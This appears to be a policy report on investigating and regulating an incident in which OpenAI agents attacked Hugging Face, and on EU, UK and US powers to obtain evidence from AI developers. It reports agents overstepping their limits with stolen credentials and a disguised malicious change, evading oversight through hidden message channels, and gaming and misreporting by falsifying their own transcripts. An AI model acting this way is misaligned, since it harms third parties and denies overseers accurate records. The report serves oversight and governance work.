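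The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained a false command or a false result. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name, not a stage in a project as they had thought.

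More analysis of the first 285 transcripts might have caught some of this, but it could not have shown what the missing agents did. OpenAI also raised the limit on AI use tenfold, and the investigators had more time to improve their methods, so comparing the visits does not isolate the effect of access.

### Questions the transcripts could not answer

The agreement excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this.

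OpenAI evidently had some of the relevant evidence. The company reported that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An outsider would need training records to examine that rise, since the July transcripts show only how the agents behaved at the end of training.

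In July, METR had said that to fully investigate causes, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Ideally, they would also test what happens when the developer removes parts of that data. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% of the agents, but not the main model.

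The agreed period was also short, from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

Some evidence was lost on July 6, when OpenAI, while dealing with an earlier security problem, switched to a fresh copy of the software that agents had used to exchange messages and so erased the old messages. The transcripts also did not show why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators suspected that an outside process had shut them down, and a line in OpenAI's job records might be enough to confirm this or rule it out.

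OpenAI had all of its own logs and plenty of AI labor, but Forlini reports that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A regulator with the same logs and no better way of deciding what to read could easily have missed the attack too.

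### Whether to trust the AI analyst

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, so the investigators relied on a model to assess an incident in which other copies of it had taken part.

At least one of the AI analyst's summaries was misleading because it did not make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and the change's description made it look like a harmless diagnostic. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behavior sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that either analyst was lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if one had been.

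Other mistakes were more ordinary. One AI analyst omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. Results also depended on how the investigators defined a behavior. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under narrow criteria, but the estimate was around 50% under looser ones.

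The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than the investigators could check. The investigators did not have time to read much of what several of the searches had found. Another week for them would probably have improved the report, while more AI labor would have added to the unread material.

Random checks are of limited help when each transcript is so long. If the investigators had read 50 transcripts in full and found nothing that the AI had missed, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it had missed something in fewer than about 6% of transcripts. That could still be about 75 of the 1,300. Reading those 50 transcripts, at 250 hours each, would take one person about seven years.

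A regulator could make better use of its human reviewers by having models from different developers analyze the same logs, then sending the reviewers to the passages where the models disagree. It could also mix in transcripts known to contain deception, to measure how often the models catch it. Both methods could still miss errors that all the models share. A developer may also refuse to let a rival's model process its confidential logs, in which case the regulator would need a model it can run on its own computers.

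### How independent the inquiry was

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. The agreement ruled out that subject by excluding the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

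Other critics said the inquiry should not be called independent, because OpenAI had defined the period it covered, supplied the data, held the power to redact, and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. Some wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

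In OpenAI's defense, it twice extended what was planned as a single two-day visit after the investigators pointed out gaps, and it eventually shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment and stood by its conclusions. It said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to them beyond what the report noted.

The extensions largely address the complaint about incomplete data, at least for the week of the attack, but they do little to address the complaint about independence, because each one was OpenAI's choice. If the company had stopped after the second visit, the investigators would have published a report based on about 30% of the activity, probably without the falsified transcripts.

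### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how high the threshold is. The law defines four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth requires all of the following:

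- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.
- The way it does so demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the incident arguably met the first two conditions and that the third was the hardest to satisfy. They also objected that the law is circular, because officials may need a report to find out whether one is required.

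The timing of the inquiry supports their objection. The falsified transcripts are some of the best evidence on the first condition, but the investigators learned of them only on their third visit, on August 15 and 16, after the hearing. The evidence still would not have settled the legal question, because the agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely trying to deceive people. The incident might also have failed the catastrophe condition.

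The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but a law can exclude minor incidents and still cover an attack by 700 agents on another company. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants the law broadened to require developers to monitor models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

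### What the EU rules cover

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, their developers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers:

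- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to Freshfields, the European Commission's draft guidance on how to apply these terms covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, including OpenAI. They have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

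A second incident does not fit clearly under these rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that they stole anything or did measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, whose spokesperson would not say when it arrived. The change OpenAI wants in California might not cover such a case either, unless the agents' conduct could have exposed confidential information.

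TNW also notes that Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack never reached the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol did. An attack by unreleased models alone could therefore be harder to bring under the Act.

The wiki case somewhat supports the view that public evidence can reveal a lot. Outside researchers found the agents' posts on an open website, and AI systems could search for similar activity on a much larger scale. Such searches could not find messages that agents exchange inside a company's network, as the agents there did before the Hugging Face attack.

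### Which records to keep and share

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organization GovAI, makes seven proposals for closing these gaps. It recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would lead to independent investigations. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, regulators would check that they did so, and the rest of the industry would learn from them. The paper also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

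The two remaining proposals matter most for AI analysis. One would specify which data developers must preserve, and the other would require more reliable ways of identifying the agent behind an action. Without them, the evidence could be gone by the time a regulator orders an investigation.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have issued similar voluntary advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that this definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and that the agencies also want reports of near misses. The agencies advise developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and to reconstruct what the agents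 did.

The gaps in the OpenAI inquiry suggest a more specific list of records:

| Record | Problem in the OpenAI inquiry | What AI analysts could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant transcripts, selected by a stated rule | The first sets covered about 30% of the activity | Trace actions to agents and estimate how much is missing |
| The exact time of every action | AI agents had to estimate the times | Compare the agents' actions with the company's alerts |
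| Messages and shared files, copied to a place the agents cannot reach | A software change erased older messages, and the surviving ones were open to alteration | Follow a plan from one agent to another |
| Job records that show when and why each agent stopped | Nobody could explain the mass stop on July 12 | Distinguish an agent's decision from an outside shutdown |
| Staff alerts and decisions | The agreement excluded OpenAI's response | Establish when the company could have acted |
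| Training records, checkpoints and a copy of the model that investigators can run | The causes of the behavior in training were out of reach | Find when the behavior first appeared and test explanations for it |

Developers would not have to send all this with every report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a simple notice may be enough while a company is still containing an incident, with a fuller account later. But the company would have to start preserving the records immediately, and officials or independent investigators would need the originals.

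Hoefer warns that a candid report also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company, since it shows what engineers knew and when. This gives companies a reason to write less. The problem is smaller if companies must automatically preserve logs, because they create the logs before they know whether the contents will be embarrassing.

Victims' records can provide a further check. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face published a detailed account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI's report. With both sets of logs, an AI system could match the actions and flag any that appear in only one set, which might expose a falsified transcript or a gap in the developer's records.

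## Legal powers to obtain information, and what regulators have obtained

OpenAI decided what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see and how long they could stay. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand evidence from developers. Britain's government testers have years of experience with frontier models but no such power, and US agencies rely on voluntary agreements and laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. If regulators mainly lack legal access, the Commission should by now be learning things that the British and Americans cannot.

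### What the EU can demand

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and similar material (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

Article 92 covers access to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

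- to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state a reason, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

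An API normally gives black-box access, or grey-box access if it also returns word probabilities. Source code is of limited use because most of what distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one is in the weights rather than the program that runs them. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, checkpoints or training data. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" may well cover inspecting the weights, but a developer could dispute that in court.

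Article 101 sets a maximum fine of 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the text of Article 101 that the EU adopted in 2024 lists those refusals under the 3% limit. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, even 1% would be about €3 billion, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Article 93 also lets the office require a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

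The Act's duties for new models took effect a year before these powers did. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a site run by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

During that first year, the AI Office questioned developers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. A dialogue is quicker than a legal dispute, and engineers may speak more freely when no fine is at stake, but the developer has more choice over what to share.

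The same document mentions that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. This partly solves the problem of models unknown outside the developer, because the office may learn that a model exists before the public does.

### Access to Mythos in spring 2026

A few months before the new powers took effect, the Commission was trying to learn more about models that are unusually good at hacking. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI voluntarily offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had started the debate, but had not gained access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the talks were not yet at a stage where he could speculate about access.

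Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected technology partners and security companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested it directly and published a report. The British government, which had no law on frontier models, therefore had better evidence about Mythos than the EU officials who were about to enforce the AI Act. More analysts in Brussels would not have changed this, because they could not have queried the model.

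The episode is weaker evidence of a lack of legal power than it first appears. When a journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had actually requested access to Mythos, he avoided the question. The Commission also had not decided which of its departments and agencies would receive OpenAI's model, and Regnier gave no details of how they would keep it secure. Anthropic may have hesitated partly for that reason. AISI, by contrast, had been testing unreleased models for more than two years, so a developer had reason to trust it with a dangerous one and could expect useful findings in return. This expertise probably helped AISI get access, so a regulator with too few skilled staff can also have trouble obtaining evidence.

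### The first formal requests

On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

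More than 30 developers received requests, according to a report cited in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The questions concerned how developers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately pressed developers that had not published a summary of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests also covered copyright and were the EU's first step to enforce the Act against developers.

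AI systems are well suited to reading the replies. If 30 developers each sent 300 pages and an official needed two minutes a page, reading them all once would take 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work. An AI system could read everything in an afternoon and list where the answers differ. Because many developers answered similar questions, the office has something close to a structured disclosure, even though it never designed a form.

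But most of the reported questions are about procedures. Officials can learn from a reply that a company has no plan for monitoring a model, or only a vague one. To find out whether a plan works, they would need alerts, transcripts and test results.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links these requests to two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The August requests covered the same three subjects, so the October news may have described the same round.

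Euronews also reported that the office sent the formal requests because it had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. This directly supports the claim that access matters, since the officials had read the voluntary material and still could not answer their questions. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see what the formal answers added.

None of these accounts mentions a demand for access to a model under Article 92, but public statements have gone much further. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying on September 11 that the Act is "fully enforced" and that the Commission can recall AI models in extreme cases. To defend a recall in court, the Commission would probably need much better evidence about the model than answers to written questions.

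### Models that never reach the market

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can use its powers on models that a company is still testing or uses only in-house. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation. Its central concepts include placing a product on the market, and Gori said that using the powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

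The Commission says that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main pre-training run until its retirement. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

A developer can benefit from this argument even if it loses. If a company objects to a request and the dispute takes a year, the model may no longer be usable, unless an earlier order required the company to preserve a copy. OpenAI said that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was no longer usable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a similar weakness in the power to restrict a model, because a company can say that it has shut the model down and is using another.

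The office also has to know when to request information. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The office has since opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models. An employee could save officials a great deal of searching by telling them which test to ask about, and could alert them to internal files that they would not find through public sources.

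### Britain's testers have no right to test

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, though in many other ways it is what an AI regulator would want to be. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting excellent technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect.

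On September 9, Ruberry (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AISI (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

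The US government then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that developers could again give AISI early access. The interruption had lasted 17 days, which is long enough to miss a model's entire testing period. AISI's staff and tools were as good as before, but they were of little use on models that AISI could not query.

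In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of a statutory right of access to models. Others concern the independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, incident reports, controls on internal use and protection for whistleblowers. The committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. A right of access would not solve this last problem, which is why the committee also lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

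The committee, too, treats good findings as requiring skills as well as access. It says the government has to assemble the right skills and keep renewing them as the technology changes.

Ministers have been cautious. In September, the minister for AI wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing, arguing that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislates alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

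Reynolds has a point, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese and could launch their models in Britain late or not at all. The risk is smaller for the EU, which has more than six times Britain's population. But a developer that withdrew from Britain would lose customers and some very capable testers. The September interruption also weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because the US government stopped the testing even though Britain had passed no law. A statutory right would at least make a company choose openly between the two governments' demands, though the company might not choose Britain's.

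### American agencies

The US government has tested frontier models since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give early access to an institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These agreements are voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that participation in the framework is also voluntary, because an executive order can't create new duties for companies unless a law authorizes them.

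The word "voluntary" may be misleading, however. That summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. An agency that can stop a product has considerable influence over its maker, even without a legal right to inspect the product. US officials may therefore get more information than they could legally demand.

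Most of what officials learn is secret. The White House says it will not publish the framework, and the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model hacks would help hackers. But De Mooy argues that the government could publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Without even that, outsiders cannot tell whether 30 days of access produced good findings or officials had too little time, expertise or information.

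The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, does not need an AI law to compel companies to produce evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency has subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

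The FTC can subpoena internal emails and drafts, which few safety testers see. In principle, these could include an estimate that the company had described more vaguely in public. Companies may respond with an enormous number of documents, which AI systems could be especially helpful in sorting. But the FTC has to connect its requests to possible harm to consumers, which might be hard to do for a frightening test result on a model that nobody can buy.

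The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, would create more suitable powers and set national rules that vary with a developer's size. Its requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

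Compulsory audits could give officials better evidence without a large increase in government staff. Their value would depend on what the auditors could see, whether the agency received the full report and who controlled its wording.

### Secrets, stolen weights and personal data

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. A Russian-language summary, *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, says the companies also considered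 having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for rival developers at the same time.

Companies have good reason to protect their secrets, since an evaluator who learns how one company made its training more efficient could pass the method to a competitor, perhaps unintentionally. But researchers quoted in the coverage worry that the information companies regard as secret is often what reveals a risk. METR encountered this problem when it assessed Anthropic.

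EU officials could still see developers' secrets, because the AI Act obliges them to keep such information confidential. A developer can therefore give the AI Office a full report and publish a shorter one. Restrictions on publication do more harm where regulators have no legal power to obtain information, because AISI or a parliamentary committee may have to rely on the public version.

A ban on working for rivals would also stop evaluators from making the comparisons between developers that METR lacked at Anthropic. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and exclusive contracts would divide this small group further.

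The risk of theft is a more serious objection to sharing weights. Someone who steals a copy can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. An agency that stored the weights of every frontier model would be an attractive target for foreign spies.

Inspectors can avoid most of this danger by working on the developer's premises and computers, so that the weights never leave. Casper and colleagues recommended a combination of technical, physical and legal safeguards in their 2024 paper. Inspectors at US nuclear plants already work on site. But AI regulators who can't take the evidence away have to bring in their own AI analysts or borrow the developer's, as METR did in the Hugging Face inquiry. They could instead install an open-weight model on an isolated machine at the site, though its analysis would probably be somewhat worse.

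Staged access would reduce the risk further. Officials would begin with documents and ordinary queries and ask for deeper access only if the results left doubts. Articles 91 and 92 already work roughly this way. Even later stages can require little access, since Goyal and colleagues found that one hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit for detecting lies.

But staged access works badly for faults that don't show up at the first stage. Automated black-box audits found nothing unusual in the models with secret loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's study, so an official who waited for a suspicious result might never examine the training data. Random deep inspections of a few models would be a sensible supplement. Article 92 may make these difficult, because the office can evaluate a model only for one of the two reasons.

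Access to deployment records and training data also raises privacy concerns. Deployment records contain customers' conversations, some about illnesses or legal trouble, and training data includes personal details from the internet. Regulators can often do without this material. The Hugging Face inquiry used transcripts of test agents, and a table of totals was usually enough for Zaccour and colleagues' bias audit. When officials need real conversations, an AI system on the developer's computers could first remove names and select the relevant passages. Officials would have to test how often this system also removed evidence.

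Using embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, would partly address all of these objections. They can read sensitive material without taking it away, and they have time to learn which records matter. The European AI Office has organized a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. METR depends on good relations with developers, which suggests that the legal basis for access is important. Evaluators whom the Commission appointed under Article 92 would still need engineers to cooperate, but the company could not simply decline to invite them back.

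### Whether powers are enough

| Body | Can it compel evidence? | What it is known to have obtained or requested | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | Information from dialogues, and formal requests to more than 30 developers | Few staff, and a preference for dialogue |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Early access to frontier models, including Mythos | Developers can refuse, and the US government can ask them to |
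| CAISI and the NSA-led group | No | Early access under voluntary arrangements | Unknown, because most of the work is secret |
| FTC | Yes | Subpoenas for documents and demands for testimony | It can investigate only matters within its own legal remit |

The EU is the best place to test whether access remains the constraint once a regulator has a legal right to it. So far, EU officials have asked for written information and, as far as is publicly known, have not demanded access to a model. Until they use this right, they have much the same evidence as before. Lack of evidence can therefore still be their binding constraint, though the law is no longer the main reason for it. They could get more evidence by sending a request, which takes few resources compared with the computing needed for a large automated analysis.

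One explanation for their restraint is a shortage of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand the office's staff for general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Cheap AI labor could read filings, draft questions and run tests for them. It would help less with negotiating access, questioning engineers or defending a fine in court, and officials would have to check its work. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. AI systems can supply some of the resources and expertise.

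Automation can do less to give regulators political backing. The Commission might hesitate to fine American companies while the US government opposes strict rules, and British ministers worry about losing access to American models. Companies know which regulators are reluctant to impose fines, and a developer that doesn't expect one has less reason to give complete answers.

It is too early to conclude that the Commission lacks the will. Christoph compares its position with the early months of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but companies began to take the law more seriously. The AI Office sent its first requests for information after three weeks, which is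 quick by comparison, but such requests are a much smaller step than formal proceedings. Christoph also says that the team behind the earlier law had more staff and long experience with competition cases.

Better analysis could also help the AI Office use its powers. Before checking compliance under Article 92, the office has to establish that the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. Suppose a developer tells the office that staff review every alert about an internal model, but the alert count in its own model report is more than they could possibly review. An AI system comparing the two documents could find the mismatch within minutes. The office would then have a specific reason to demand access and a much better idea of which logs its evaluators should ask to see.
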